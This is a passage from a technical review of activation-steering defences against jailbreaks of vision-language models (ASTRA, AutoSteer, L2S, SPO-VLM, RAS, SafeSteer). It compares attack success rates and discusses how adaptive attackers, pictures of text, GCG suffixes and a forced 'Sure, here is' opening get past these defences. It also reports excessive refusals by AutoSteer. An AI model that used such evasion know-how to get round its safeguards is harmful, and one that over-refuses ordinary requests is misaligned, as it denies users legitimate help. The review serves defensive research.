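The losses grow with α. At α = 50, a centred cosine of 0.1 shifts an activation by five times its own length, and even the chance-level cosine of 0.016 shifts it by about 0.8 times its length. Park and colleagues had an interest in their own defence performing well, and they chose these settings by testing against FigStep, which uses pictures of written text, not the kind of attack ASTRA is built from. A smaller α might have been enough against optimised images alone. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, where they used the original implementation without retuning, the MM-Vet score fell by only 0.8 points.

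ASTRA did better on the other measurements. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it raised the rate of unnecessary refusals from 4.0% to 5.4% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 24.2% on OR-Bench, a harder test of the same kind. Text generation was also faster with ASTRA than with any other defence tested.

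## How ASTRA fared against known, unseen and adaptive attacks

In Wang and colleagues' own tests on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, ASTRA stopped most attacks of the kind used to build its steering vectors. It also stopped attacks of other kinds, though less consistently. When the attacker knew the defence, jailbreaks succeeded about 62% of the time on Qwen2-VL, a third of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and a fifth on MiniGPT-4.

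### Test design and judges

The team used PGD to turn 55 ImageNet photographs into attack images at each of the four strengths, with 25 for tuning and 30 for the final test. For the jailbreak test, they paired each of 110 harmful requests from AdvBench and Anthropic-HHH with one of the 30 test images at random. For the toxicity test, the model had to continue 100 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that includes some that are already offensive. None of these prompts were used to make the images.

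The test has only 110 requests, so its results are imprecise. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way at an ASR of 15%, and about 9 at 60%. Each request also gets only one attempt, and an attacker who can try again will do better. If each attempt had an 11% chance of success, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. Attempts at the same request are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 11%.

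A classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, determined which answers counted as successful jailbreaks. Its developers had found that it agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4 did. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues later attacked two text models with requests from AdvBench, one of ASTRA's two sources, and labelled 1,040 answers by hand. But the classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers they considered successful attacks and counted 6 others as successful. On one of the models, 14 of its 16 misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or reviews.

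Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four judges, including HarmBench's, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. That result covers only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their warning about defences does apply to ASTRA: a model can appear robust because the judge misses harm in answers written in that model's style. Wang and colleagues used the same judge with and without the defence, but steering changes how a model writes, so the judge's errors may not cancel out. These errors could easily explain a gap of 3 points between two defences, but are unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points.

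Detoxify, which scored the toxicity test, has trouble distinguishing very toxic texts from one another. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives three quite different answers from another model that all scored just below the maximum of 1 and within 0.003 of each other. A high average therefore indicates that most answers were toxic but gives little information about how bad they were.

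### Attacks of the kind ASTRA was built for

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with three other VLM defences and two steering vectors derived from text. Self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. JailGuard compares the model's responses to altered copies of the input image. ECSO converts unsafe images into text so that the language model's safety training can take effect. One of the text vectors represents refusal, and the other represents text jailbreak templates.

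The table averages the results over the four attack strengths, in percent. Its first row shows the undefended models with unaltered photographs.

| Defence | ASR, MiniGPT-4 | ASR, Qwen2-VL | ASR, LLaVA-1.5 | Toxicity, MiniGPT-4 | Toxicity, Qwen2-VL | Toxicity, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 24.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 30.7 | 38.5 | 75.0 |
| None | 48.6 | 71.5 | 54.3 | 48.8 | 52.8 | 84.8 |
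| Self-reminder | 39.3 | 48.9 | 25.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 83.3 |
| JailGuard | 29.5 | 19.1 | 23.2 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 76.2 |
| ECSO | 37.5 | 30.5 | 20.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 71.3 |
| Text vector, refusal | 19.1 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 30.9 | 45.1 | 64.1 |
| Text vector, jailbreak templates | 38.2 | 69.1 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
| ASTRA | 11.7 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 34.8 |

Across three models, two tests and four attack strengths, ASTRA had the lowest score in 23 of 24 comparisons. It tied with JailGuard in the other, which used jailbreak images of unlimited strength on Qwen2-VL. Some of the leads are too small to matter. For example, on LLaVA-1.5 at ε = 64/255, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 13.6% for ASTRA and 14.6% for ECSO, a difference of one request.

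ASTRA also had an advantage over the other defences. Wang and colleagues built its vector for each attack strength from images made with the same algorithm, strength and kind of target text as the test images, and they tuned α on more images of that kind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, cautions that using the same attack to build and test a defence probably overstates its robustness. In practice, a defender also wouldn't know the strength of an incoming attack. When the team tried each vector against the other strengths, most still worked, but the vector built from unlimited-strength images did poorly against the three limited strengths.

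Qwen2-VL complied with none of the 110 requests when they came with ordinary photographs instead of adversarial images. Under attack with ASTRA in place, it complied with 5% to 18%, so the defence removed most of the attacker's gain but did not restore the original behaviour. MiniGPT-4 complied less often under attack with ASTRA than it had with ordinary photographs and no defence, so steering evidently suppressed some harmful answers that the model would have given even without an attack.

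Wang and colleagues cite the weak results of the two text vectors as their reason for taking ASTRA's vector from images. The Qwen2-VL results support that choice, since the jailbreak-template vector hardly changed ASR and raised toxicity by 14 points. The results for the other models support it less. On LLaVA-1.5, both text vectors did about as well as JailGuard and ECSO on the jailbreak test, and on MiniGPT-4 the refusal vector was second only to ASTRA.

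ASTRA's lead may also come partly from its gate. Wang and colleagues object that a refusal vector raises refusals on all inputs, which suggests that they applied the text vectors at a fixed strength, whatever the input. If so, we can't tell from the results how much of the lead is due to taking the vector from images.

### Attacks of other kinds

To test unseen attacks, Wang and colleagues used one vector per model, derived from the jailbreak images at ε = 16/255, and left α unchanged. They used PGD and two related algorithms, Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM, to optimise 12 pictures unlike the ImageNet photographs, including stripes, sketches and paintings. They also tried GCG, a text-only attack that optimises an adversarial suffix. These tests used 55 requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests.

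The structured attacks came from MM-SafetyBench. Wang and colleagues drew ten questions from each of eight scenarios, for a total of 80 per image type. The table gives ASR in percent, without and with ASTRA.

| Attack | MiniGPT-4, none | MiniGPT-4, ASTRA | Qwen2-VL, none | Qwen2-VL, ASTRA | LLaVA-1.5, none | LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 13.8 | 3.8 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 8.8 |
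| Written phrase | 43.8 | 11.3 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| Picture and phrase | 43.3 | 8.8 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 70.9 | 5.5 | 74.6 | 21.8 | 69.1 | 1.8 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 78.2 | 12.7 | 80.0 | 14.6 | 74.6 | 1.8 |
| Auto-PGD, 16/255 | 74.6 | 5.5 | 76.4 | 15.8 | 80.6 | 1.2 |
| Auto-PGD, 32/255 | 76.4 | 10.9 | 77.6 | 15.8 | 90.3 | 0.6 |
| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 78.2 | 16.4 | 80.0 | 18.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 |
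| MI-FGSM, 32/255 | 79.1 | 13.6 | 78.2 | 18.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| GCG (text only) | 58.2 | 9.1 | 81.8 | 30.9 | 92.7 | 14.6 |

ASTRA lowered ASR in every row, and by the most for optimised images. The three optimisers all follow the model's gradients, so they are not three fully separate tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against counting near-identical attacks as a diverse set. However, the pictures and requests were new, and the attacks were stronger than those in the main test because the team optimised the images on the same 55 requests that they then scored. The stronger attacks may be why 15% to 22% of the PGD attacks on Qwen2-VL still succeeded against ASTRA here, compared with less than 4% in an earlier version of the paper that also used unfamiliar pictures.

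More surprisingly, a vector computed from images cut the success of GCG, a text attack, by 49 to 78 points, although text-derived vectors had given inconsistent protection against images. Wang and colleagues suggest that ASTRA's vector captures a direction common to harmful behaviour, however an attacker triggers it.

The results for structured attacks on Qwen2-VL count against that explanation. When the request was a written phrase, ASTRA reduced successes from 31 to 27 out of 80, which is well within the margin of error. The strongest structured attack on this model combines the phrase with a generated picture, and ASTRA reduced its successes from 49 to 32, or from 61.25% to 40%. With the same vector and α, ASTRA had removed at least 71% of the successful attacks that used optimised images. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 were better protected, though a quarter of the combined images still worked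 on LLaVA-1.5.

ASTRA's vector comes from optimised noise, which legible text does not contain. The harmful answers that written phrases elicit from Qwen2-VL may lie in a different direction, or the direction may be right but the centred cosine too small for the gate to steer strongly. The first fault would require a better vector and the second a better gate, but success rates alone are not enough to identify the fault. As tested, ASTRA would leave a Qwen2-VL service in need of a second defence against pictures of text, which are also the easiest image attacks to make.

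### An attacker who knows the defence

For the adaptive test, Wang and colleagues made 30 images to attack the defended model, assuming the attacker knew its weights, steering vector, centre and α. The table compares the results with those for attackers who ignore the defence, in percent and again averaged over the four strengths. The last column gives the share of ASTRA's original reduction that remains under the adaptive attack.

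| Model and measure | No defence | ASTRA, attacker ignores it | ASTRA, attacker knows it | Reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, ASR | 48.6 | 11.7 | 18.6 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL, ASR | 71.5 | 11.2 | 61.6 | 16 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ASR | 54.3 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 50 |
| MiniGPT-4, toxicity | 48.8 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 74 |
| Qwen2-VL, toxicity | 52.8 | 5.9 | 17.4 | 75 |
| LLaVA-1.5, toxicity | 84.8 | 34.8 | 65.1 | 39 |

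On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA gives little protection against jailbreaks when the attacker accounts for it. ASR is 58% to 69% depending on the attack strength, compared with 67% to 76% for the undefended model and 5% to 18% when the attacker ignores ASTRA. At ε = 16/255, ten fewer of the 110 requests succeed with ASTRA than without it. A difference of that size could be due to chance in a single comparison, but ASR is lower with ASTRA at all four strengths, so a small benefit probably remains.

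Wang and colleagues say the results show "robust protection" in most cases, and they call it a strong and often unrealistic assumption that an attacker would know the defence fully. Their description of the results is fair for MiniGPT-4. It is generous for LLaVA-1.5, where a third of the jailbreaks succeed and toxicity rises most of the way back to its undefended level. It doesn't fit the jailbreak results on Qwen2-VL, the newest and most capable of the three models and the one the team used to test attribution and centring.

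How realistic this assumption is depends on the deployment. A company that runs an open model behind its own service could keep the vector, the centre and α secret, so an outsider would know less than the attacker in this test. Security researchers still usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on them can fail all at once. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes this assumption in its checklist. Wang and colleagues tested attackers with complete knowledge of the defence and attackers with none, and the ASR for Qwen2-VL differed by about 50 points between the two. Most real attackers would be somewhere in between.

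The adaptive figures may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. According to the same guide, an attack should succeed more often as its perturbation limit grows, because every image allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. In the adaptive toxicity test on Qwen2-VL, however, the score falls from 24.6% at ε = 16/255 to 9.3% at 64/255. If the defence had stayed the same, this would mean that the attack at 64/255 had missed images at least as effective as those it found at 16/255. But the drop is only a warning sign here, because ASTRA uses a different vector at each strength and the images also have to work on prompts they were not optimised for.

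The adaptive test also seems to have built on the weaker of two attack set-ups. In the main test, PGD images with limited perturbations had an ASR of 52% to 56% on LLaVA-1.5 without a defence. In the test of unseen attacks, images tuned to the requests being tested reached 69% to 90% on the same undefended model. The requests differ, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

For image classifiers, the guide expects an attack with no limit to reach 100% eventually. Jailbreaks have no such clear end point, since a judge has to decide what counts as success and one image must serve many requests. *Position* (2025) argues that generative models have made attacks and defences harder to benchmark. The adaptive figures are best taken as a lower bound on the attacker's success. For Qwen2-VL, the bound is already high enough to show that the defence fails against an adaptive attack. For MiniGPT-4,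 an ASR of 19% could reflect either a strong defence or an attack that wasn't pushed far enough.

### What the steered models answer

With ASTRA, Qwen2-VL under attack gets a lower toxicity score than the undefended model does with unaltered photographs. The undefended model scores 38.5% on those photographs because many of the prompts invite an offensive continuation whatever the image shows. A defence that only cancelled the attack would return the score to about that level. With ASTRA, the score is 15.5% against the weakest perturbations and 0.07% against unlimited ones. Even when the attacker knows the defence, it is 9% to 25%.

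The steered model therefore behaves differently from an unattacked one, as the published examples show. Asked to extend a crude dictionary-style definition, Qwen2-VL replied that the sentence was incomplete and requested more context. LLaVA-1.5 began to repeat an insulting sentence, broke off mid-word and described a close-up of a lizard. MiniGPT-4 gave a confused refusal, saying that it could not "complete that image" because of inappropriate language. All three answers earn a low toxicity score, but only MiniGPT-4's amounts to a refusal.

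The examples of structured attacks vary in the same way. Qwen2-VL read out a phrase about cults that involve illegal activities and then declined to help, which is what a developer would want. Given a picture of a street with a phrase about evading taxes, LLaVA-1.5 advised the man in the picture to watch out for traffic. MiniGPT-4 described a group of people in front of a wall with writing on it.

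Some of the undefended answers printed beside them are hardly dangerous. Without steering, LLaVA-1.5 suggested evading taxes by buying a double-decker bus with a hidden compartment to hide the taxes in. MiniGPT-4 introduced its answer as methods for engaging in hate speech without consequences, but then recommended education and respectful dialogue. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asks and producing something that could cause harm. The bus plan does what was asked but could hardly cause harm, so replacing it with traffic advice prevents little harm. ASR counts either kind of answer as a success if the judge accepts it.

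On the toxicity images, ASTRA lowered perplexity from 140 to 40 for Qwen2-VL and from 51 to 10 for MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the defended models consistently give valid, harmless responses. But a stock apology or a plain description of a lizard would also have low perplexity, so the results can't establish that.

*Seeing the Threat* (2025) sorts answers more finely, into refusals, answers that fail to follow the instruction, and successful attacks. In its tests, Llama 3.2 Vision failed to follow instructions 76% of the time, so a model can have a low ASR because it isn't doing the task. Applied to ASTRA, this sorting would count the lizard and the traffic advice as failures to follow the instruction.

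*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) steered VLMs and measured what share of their answers warned about a risk and what share were coherent, neither of which ASTRA's evaluation measures. Without steering, 42% to 53% of the answers from three models contained a warning. Steering toward "unsafe" raised that share while the answers stayed coherent, whereas a random direction of the same length raised it by at most 5 points. Given a request to use a photograph as the cover of a camera listing, the steered Qwen2.5-VL generated an objection that an ID card was visible in it. The experiment used everyday hazards rather than jailbreaks, but measuring the same two shares for ASTRA's answers would show how many of the attacks it stopped ended in a refusal that the user could understand.

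## Steering strength set by a separate risk estimate (2025)

ASTRA uses one vector both to measure how harmful an activation looks and to set the steering direction. If that vector misses a kind of attack, detection and steering both fail. Several methods from 2025 estimate the risk in other ways. AutoSteer (July) uses a trained classifier, Learning to Steer (August) uses a network that predicts the whole shift, and Risk-adaptive Activation Steering (October) measures how close the model already is to refusing.

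### AutoSteer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activation $h$ of a prompt at one layer and outputs the probability $s$ that the prompt is harmful:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big), \qquad g(s) = \begin{cases}1 & s \ge 0.5\\ 0 & s < 0.5\end{cases}$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns $h$ into 64 numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. $W_2$ then combines the rest into a single number, which the sigmoid function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The gate $g$ is binary, either open or shut.

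The harmful training examples were 3,000 prompts from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs harmful text with harmless images. GPT-4o created the safe examples by replacing each harmful word in harmful sentences with a harmless one of the same part of speech, so that the probe could not rely on sentence structure.

To choose the layer, the team took the difference $\delta$ between the activations of each harmful sentence and its safe twin, then averaged the cosine between the differences from all $N(N-1)/2$ combinations of two pairs:

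$$\mathrm{SAS}(l) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\delta_l^{(i)}, \delta_l^{(j)}\big)$$

A high score means harmful wording shifts the activations in much the same direction whatever the topic. Choosing layers by this score gave layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision and layer 24 in Chameleon, a model that converts images and text into one shared set of tokens.

When the gate opens, a refusal module changes the vectors $e_v$ with which the model scores each possible next token $v$:

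$$e_v' = \big(I + \epsilon\, g(s)\, W\big)e_v$$

Wu and colleagues trained $W$ to make the model answer harmful prompts with a stock apology, and they set ε to 0.1. The model scores a token by multiplying its last activation $h_L$ with $e_v$, and

$$h_L^{\top}(I + \epsilon W)\,e_v = (h_L + \epsilon W^{\top}h_L)^{\top}e_v$$

The module is therefore equivalent to adding $\epsilon W^{\top}h_L$ to the last activation, which is a form of activation steering.

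The strength ε is the same for every input that opens the gate. Scaling it with the probe's score would have made little difference, since the scores cluster near 0 and 1. Stronger steering was also not always safer. In one example, a request for help with stealing skis, the answer became more detailed at ε = 0.03, drifted off topic at 0.06, turned unsafe again at 0.07 and became a refusal at 0.08.

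On LLaVA-OneVision, AutoSteer cut ASR on VLSafe from 60.0% to 4.2%. On a second benchmark, ASR fell from 44.8% to 3.6% when only the text was harmful, from 30.0% to 9.6% when both text and image were, and from 70.6% to zero when only the image was. The last result is the most relevant to unseen attacks, because the probe had trained on no harmful images. However, the team had added 3,000 harmful images from the dataset behind this benchmark to the refusal module's training data. The harmful images in the test were also violent or pornographic pictures paired with a harmless question, such as a request for a description, rather than images altered to jailbreak the model.

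On Chameleon, ASR for harmful images fell only from 52.0% to 43.7%. Wu and colleagues trained a probe on each of several layers, but none detected these images. A probe can use only distinctions already present in the model's activations.

### Learning to Steer

Some sensitive questions have a better safe answer than a refusal. For example, someone who asks for medical advice may need to hear that they should see a doctor. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents L2S, a method in which the input determines the direction of the shift as well as its size.

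For each training query $X$, they appended two alternative continuations. One treated the request as unsafe, or as a matter for a human expert, and the other treated it as fine for the model to answer. The difference between the activations at layer 15 gives a steering vector for that query alone:

$$z_X = h_{15}(X^+) - h_{15}(X^-)$$

Nobody can write such continuations for a query that has not arrived yet, so a small network $g_\Theta$ learns to predict $z_X$ from the activation of the query's last token at layer 30. Training minimises the squared error $\|z_X - g_\Theta(h_{30}(X))\|^2$. The network has two layers and 100 hidden units. As the model writes its answer, L2S updates every new token at layer 15:

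$$h' = h + \alpha\, g_\Theta\big(h_{30}(X)\big)$$

L2S has no threshold, so it leaves a harmless input alone only if the network predicts a shift near zero. The safety training teaches the network which safe behaviour suits a query, but not whether the query needs steering, because every training query is harmful or asks for legal, financial or medical advice. The training set was 80% of a 1,531-query subset of MM-SafetyBench made up entirely of such queries.

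Parekh and colleagues tested L2S with LLaVA-1.5 on the other 20%. The table compares L2S with fixed vectors. The unsafe score is the share of answers whose estimated probability of being harmful exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. The third column covers only the advice questions.

| Steering | Unsafe score | Answers that suggest an expert, % | Answer quality, 0 to 9 |
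|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0 | 6.92 |
| Random vector | 0.183 | 22.4 | 6.36 |
| Average of all training vectors | 0.161 | 32.9 | 6.61 |
| Average, harmful-request continuations only | 0.089 | 27.6 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 39.5 | 6.56 |

A fixed vector did almost as well as L2S on harmful answers. The gap of 0.007 is about two answers in a test set of some 300. L2S did better at referring people to experts, but the sample is small. The referral rates are all multiples of 1/76, which suggests that there were 76 questions and that L2S made nine more referrals than the fixed vector that did best on harmful answers.

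The random vector is a stricter control than the one in ASTRA's evaluation, because here it has the same length as the real steering vectors. It reduced the unsafe score by a third but also lowered answer quality, so strong steering in any direction works partly by disrupting the model. The training and test queries came from the same benchmark and used the same image format, a generated picture with the harmful phrase written below it, so the test provides no evidence about unseen attacks.

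In later work on text-only models, the steering direction also depends on the input. CAM-Steer, from *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), estimates a separate risk for each category of harm by comparing the activation with safe and unsafe prototypes. It combines the categories' safety directions according to those risks, then rotates the activation toward the combined direction without changing its length.

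### SPO-VLM

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, put their training effort into the steering vector instead of the gate. SPO-VLM starts from a weighted sum of three difference-of-means vectors, one for each of three collections of toxic or harmful prompts:

$$v = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2 + 0.4\,v_3$$

A second stage adjusts $v$ by reinforcement learning while the model's weights stay fixed. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with an undesired one, and the reward combines low toxicity with agreement between image and caption. The formulas include no gate, so the same $v$ applies to every input. Wu, Jin and colleagues use "adaptive" to describe how they build the vector. They steered layer 14 of Qwen2-VL and layer 20 of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5.

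On Qwen2-VL, the first stage cut ASR on AdvBench from 75.0% to 11.0%, and the second cut it to 6.4%. The second stage reduced toxicity more than it reduced ASR. Toxicity fell from 30.7% to 21.0% after the first stage and to 11.5% after the second. On the structured attacks of MM-SafetyBench, which were not used in training, ASR was lower than with ASTRA on all three models.

SPO-VLM's advantage in ordinary use is less certain. In this comparison, ASTRA cut LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 28.6 to 14.9, while SPO-VLM cut it to 20.2. But both ASTRA's developers and Park et al. found that ASTRA lowered the same model's score by 2 points or less, so the ASTRA baseline here was probably set too strong.

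### Risk-adaptive Activation Steering

Park and Choi (2025), in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced RAS, which Park and colleagues later tested more widely and renamed MoRAS. Their starting point was that VLMs pay too little attention to the dangerous part of an image. They asked LLaVA-1.5 how to make the item in the image, using 100 photographs of safe objects, such as chairs, and 100 of unsafe ones, such as firearms. They then measured how well the activations separated the two groups:

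$$\mathrm{FDR} = (\mu_s - \mu_u)^{\top}(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_u + \epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the groups' mean activations, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ describe their spread, and the small constant ε keeps the inverse stable. Separation was low throughout the model. A safety instruction alone did not improve it, but a one-sentence description of the image did, and the two together improved it further.

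Park and colleagues attribute this to attention, which shifted toward the object when the description was added. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the description puts the dangerous object into words, where the model's refusal training applies. This can't explain the whole effect, because separation fell again when they removed the image and kept the description.

The first stage of RAS applies this finding by having the model write one sentence about anything in the image that matters for safety. RAS then places a safety instruction and that sentence before the user's query. The prompt for the sentence also asks the model to read out any text in the image, to account for pictures of written requests.

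In the second stage, the model generates the first three tokens of an answer to this longer query, and RAS compares its predictions with those of a typical refusal:

$$S = \cos\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{3}\gamma^{\,n-1}\hat y^{\,n},\; \sum_{n=1}^{3}\gamma^{\,n-1}\hat y_p^{\,n}\Big), \qquad r = \sigma\big(\alpha(S - S_b)\big)$$

The vector $\hat y^{\,n}$ contains the model's probabilities for every possible $n$th token. Its counterpart $\hat y_p^{\,n}$ comes from a prototype $\mu^n$, the average last-layer activation at that position over the model's replies to 50 harmful text questions that GPT-4 wrote. With γ = 0.3, the first token gets 72% of the weight.

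Park and colleagues set the baseline $S_b$ to the average similarity over 100 calibration queries from AutoSteer's training data. They chose α so that the risk $r$ is close to 1 when $S$ = 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $S_b$ = 0.712 and α = 15.955. A query with $S$ = 0.6 has a risk of 0.14, one with $S$ = 0.85 has a risk of 0.90, and one with $S$ near 0 has a risk of about 0.00001. For clearly harmless inputs, this gate is much closer to zero than ASTRA's, which is above zero for every positive cosine.

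The third stage returns to the user's original query and moves its last-layer activation toward the prototype:

$$h' = h + r(\mu^n - h) = (1-r)\,h + r\,\mu^n$$

At $r$ = 1, the prototype replaces the activation completely. RAS steers only the last layer, and only for the first three tokens, so it in effect blends the model's own opening words with those of an apology and then lets the model continue unaided. The blending is visible at intermediate strengths, where LLaVA-1.5 began one answer with "It'm difficult" when asked whether a cat or a dog was larger.

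Steering in proportion to risk works almost like a switch. When Park and colleagues fixed $r$ at 0.25 for every input, FigStep, an attack that uses pictures of written requests, still succeeded 56.4% of the time. At 0.5 it succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 23.9. When the risk estimate set $r$, FigStep succeeded 2.8% of the time and the MM-Vet score stayed at 30.5.

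Most of the protection comes from the first stage. When the model answered the longer query without steering, FigStep's ASR was also 2.8%, and the MM-Vet score was 28.6. On this model, the risk estimate and the steering together recovered about two MM-Vet points but contributed little to safety.

### Learned gates and projection gates

A projection gate with a single threshold has a flat boundary, with the inputs it steers on one side. Suppose that, along some direction $x$, harmless inputs lie at 0, optimised images at +2 and pictures of text at −2. No single cut separates the harmless inputs from both attacks. A network with two ReLU units can do it, because

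$$\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0) = |x|$$

and a threshold of 1 then catches both. AutoSteer's probe has 64 such units and can learn far more complicated boundaries. SafeSteer, which came out two months later, also includes a trained classifier.

The network learns the second half of that formula only if its training data include pictures of text. If the examples lie only at 0 and +2, a single threshold at 1 separates them perfectly, and the network classifies everything at −2 as harmless. The network also needs more training data than a projection because it has more weights. For activations with 4,096 entries, its 64 units have about 262,000 weights, compared with 4,096 for a projection. Each model also needs its own probe.

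Park and colleagues tested AutoSteer, ASTRA and RAS against the same attacks. SPA-VL pairs harmful queries with images, and JOOD blends harmful and harmless images into unfamiliar ones. The optimised images are made with Qi and colleagues' method and paired with harmful text prompts. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Model | Defence | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JOOD | Optimised images |
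|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 47.2 | 59.3 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 43.1 |
| | AutoSteer | 8.3 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| | ASTRA | 41.5 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 17.4 |
| | RAS | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 15.1 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 16.7 | 37.1 |
| | AutoSteer | 0.2 | 2.3 | 15.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| | ASTRA | 11.3 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 13.7 |
| | RAS | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
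| Qwen-VL-Chat | None | 12.5 | 52.4 | 33.1 | 9.6 | 20.3 |
| | AutoSteer | 2.3 | 46.4 | 28.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| | ASTRA | 8.3 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| | RAS | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

AutoSteer worked better against attacks that resemble its training data. Its probe was trained on harmful text, and AutoSteer substantially lowered ASR for optimised images, where the text is also harmful. It barely helped LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen-VL-Chat against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where the text is harmless and the request is in the image. Wu and colleagues had left MM-SafetyBench out of their own tests because they thought it too similar to VLSafe. On LLaVA-OneVision, the model they developed AutoSteer on, it did help against FigStep, but more than half of the MM-SafetyBench successes remained.

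The gate is more likely to be at fault, since the refusal module works when the gate opens. On LLaVA-1.5, the gate often opened for the wrong inputs. AutoSteer raised unnecessary refusals from 4.0% to 62.4% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 89.3% on OR-Bench. With RAS, the rates were 7.2% and 27.7%. AutoSteer's own tests of ordinary use could not have revealed this problem because they used questions about everyday scenes and academic subjects.

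ASTRA's projection failed on different attacks. It did little against SPA-VL or JOOD on LLaVA-1.5 but more against FigStep, which Park and colleagues had used to tune it. Neither kind of gate was reliably better than the other on attacks that had not been used to build it.

RAS had the most consistent results, and its calibration data contained none of these attacks. The earlier version of RAS did take its baseline from SPA-VL, but switching between the two sources hardly changed the results. RAS probably works on a wider range of attacks because it relies on the whole model's refusal training, while AutoSteer relies on a few thousand labelled examples. RAS needs an extra description of about 18 to 35 tokens for each query, but its preparation takes under two minutes, compared with about 36 for AutoSteer.

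This gate can also be fooled, because it measures the opening words of the answer and a prompt can dictate those words. Park and colleagues added an instruction to the MM-SafetyBench queries telling the model to answer with "Sure, here is". On LLaVA-1.5, this raised the ASR with RAS from 2.6% to 28.9%, compared with 44.2% for the undefended model. RAS still did better than the other six defences in that test, but it lost most of its advantage to an attack that requires no access to the model.

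An attacker with the model's weights could also optimise an image against the defence itself, and none of the four teams reports testing this. AutoSteer's probe is differentiable, so the attacker could add a loss term that keeps $s$ below 0.5. RAS would be harder to attack this way because the image would also have to make the model describe it as harmless, and the model writes that description one discrete token at a time.

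## SafeSteer and the safety subspace (September 2025)

SafeSteer also leaves detection to a trained classifier, but it computes a new steering vector for every input. Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, released it in September 2025. ASTRA and similar defences get their vector by averaging differences in activations over many examples. Zeng and colleagues' main objection is that averaging ignores how much these differences vary in meaning and produces a noisy direction.

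### A steering vector for each input

SafeSteer compares the model's activations for the user's image $I$ and text $T$ with its activations for the same input plus a safety prefix $s$, a phrase that begins "As an AI assistant". The difference at a chosen layer $l$ is the raw steering vector:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = a^l(I,\, T \oplus s) - a^l(I,\, T)$$

The image and the request appear in both terms, so much of their content cancels out and the vector mostly reflects what the prefix does to this input. SafeSteer can compute the difference directly because it uses the same prefix for every query, whereas L2S tailored its continuations to each query and needed a trained network to predict a similar difference.

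Some indirect evidence supports fitting the vector to the input. On LLaVA-1.5, Park and colleagues compared a single global refusal vector with query-specific ones. At layer 14, the average ASR was 36.6% with the global vector and 13.1% with the query-specific vectors. At the last layer, it was 25.9% and 8.3%, respectively. However, their formula differs from SafeSteer's, and SafeSteer's component tests do not include an averaged vector.

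### The safety subspace

Before deployment, the defender collects raw vectors from many malicious and benign inputs and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $A$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the matrix:

$$A = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions. The first captures the largest share of the collected vectors' total squared length, the second captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first $D$ columns form a matrix $B$, whose columns span the safety subspace.

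For each new input, SafeSteer splits the raw vector into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, then recombines them with different weights:

$$v_{\text{proj}} = BB^{\top}v_{\text{raw}}, \qquad v_{\text{final}} = \gamma_{\text{amp}}\,v_{\text{proj}} + \gamma_{\text{sup}}\,(v_{\text{raw}} - v_{\text{proj}})$$

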